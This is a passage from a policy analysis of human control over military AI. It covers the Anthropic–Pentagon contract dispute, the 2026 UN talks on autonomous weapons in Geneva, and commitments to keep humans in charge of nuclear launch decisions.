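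ARI also wants companies to show, before they win a contract, that their systems are robust and that people can oversee them. A standard document would list the tests performed, the type of training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. These requirements should help where a decision window cannot, because they do not depend on the communications link or the operator's reactions.

Governments that prefer flexibility argue that no single rule fits every weapon. Russia told other states in September 2026 that each country should choose its own methods of human control, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey said the experts' references to control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control", according to another UN transcript. But ARI does not ask for constant control, and its proposal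 treats a naval gun differently from an attack drone.

A better argument for flexibility is that a fixed rule may stay in force after the facts that justified it have changed. If software became much better than people at telling tanks from tractors, a compulsory human check might block more good attacks than bad ones. Congress could deal with that by making the rule expire unless renewed by a vote. But flexibility cannot provide assurance to anyone outside the chain of command, because almost any arrangement can count as "appropriate".

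### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to have its Pentagon contract exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to ARI, the Pentagon used Claude during operations against Iran, inside an intelligence-processing system called Maven.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. The company had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not taken up the offer.

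The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued the administration in March.

The two sides' stated positions were close, since neither said it wanted Claude to run fully autonomous weapons at that time. They disagreed about who should control the restriction. "Any lawful purpose" gives little protection because US law does not ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. A contract would have been harder to change. Like a signed mission file, it would also apply before launch, so jamming could not weaken it.

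The Pentagon's objection resembles Strategic Air Command's old worry about locks on Minuteman missiles. If a supplier can decide in the middle of a war that some use breaks its terms, a valid order may fail for reasons that no commander controls. This also raises a problem of civilian control, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The Pentagon's objection is strongest against a supplier that could switch its product off, and weaker against a restriction that both sides sign in advance, since the Pentagon can then plan around it or buy from someone else.

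The June memorandum settled the matter in the government's favour, at least as policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the memorandum orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Contracts must also bar suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). These requirements reduce the risk that a supplier will cause a failed release, but they also remove one outside check on wrongful release while the Pentagon is rewriting its own checks.

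### The Geneva talks

The UN experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

The Washington Post investigation attributed major changes to the United States and Russia. According to 谭, the two countries each brought roughly ten lawyers to a closed session on the last day and rewrote the text faster than small delegations could follow. They removed requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, and that users take ethics into account. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also says the text lost a requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

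Some of the deleted provisions resemble Directive 3000.09, as 谭 points out. The United States was therefore resisting internationally some of what it already required at home. The most likely reason is that it can waive or rewrite a directive whenever it wants, whereas other governments could hold it to an international text. It may also have wanted to avoid committing in Geneva to rules the Pentagon was about to revise.

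The full convention met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so one state's objection can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was enough.

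Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold favours a treaty, but the account is detailed and agrees with Jurist's on the outcome. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present could explain. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

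The experts have 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". It is a small step from the experts' previous task, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Any state can still block a binding protocol in 2028, so the convention is unlikely to produce new law before then and may never do so. Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could agree on one without Russia or the United States, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out.

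### Why nuclear weapons get a firmer rule

Governments have been more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The following month, section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section mentions how the weapons work, how messages from command authorities are checked, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

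States give up very little by making these promises. Presidents and party leaders want to keep nuclear decisions for themselves, and they may face one once in a lifetime, if ever. They can also protect their ability to retaliate in ways that leave a person in charge, such as submarines or pre-delegation to generals. A comparable rule for drones would affect thousands of attacks a day, many of them under jamming, and each failed release might lead to soldiers' deaths.

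A state also loses less if its rival breaks a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches than if it breaks a similar promise about drones. If China secretly automated its launch orders, an American president could still make launch decisions just as well. But an army whose drones hold fire when jammed may lose ground to one whose drones keep attacking. Neither army can easily check the other's drones, because the difference may be a software setting. Since most drone mistakes do far less damage than a nuclear one, governments can more easily imagine accepting some of them to win a war.

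The nuclear rule is firm partly because it is vague. The Lima statement does not define human control or provide for inspections, and it commits only two of the nuclear powers. A system like Perimeter might satisfy it, if people in the bunker really can refuse to send the launch order. Section 1638 is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. If states had to agree on how many minutes a president must have for a launch decision, or which warning data AI may filter, they would probably argue as they did in Geneva.

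The promises also focus on the decision and the steps that follow it. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington, argues that this focus is too narrow. It raises much the same concern as Shanahan, that AI in intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations can leave a leader with the final choice but little real control over it.

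The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are regular, independent examinations of a country's nuclear forces and everything connected to them, aimed at preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but NTI doubts that either assumption still holds. It adds that most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI, so a useful review would need both kinds of expertise.

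Such reviews hardly affect the always requirement, because they add no step to the launch process unless a government acts on their findings. In 1961, for example, the Fletcher committee's study of Minuteman found a fault in the inhibit command that engineers could have missed by testing each part separately. Reviewers today could start with the false report about the Chinese ship and trace how close a similar report might get to a president before anyone had to check its source.
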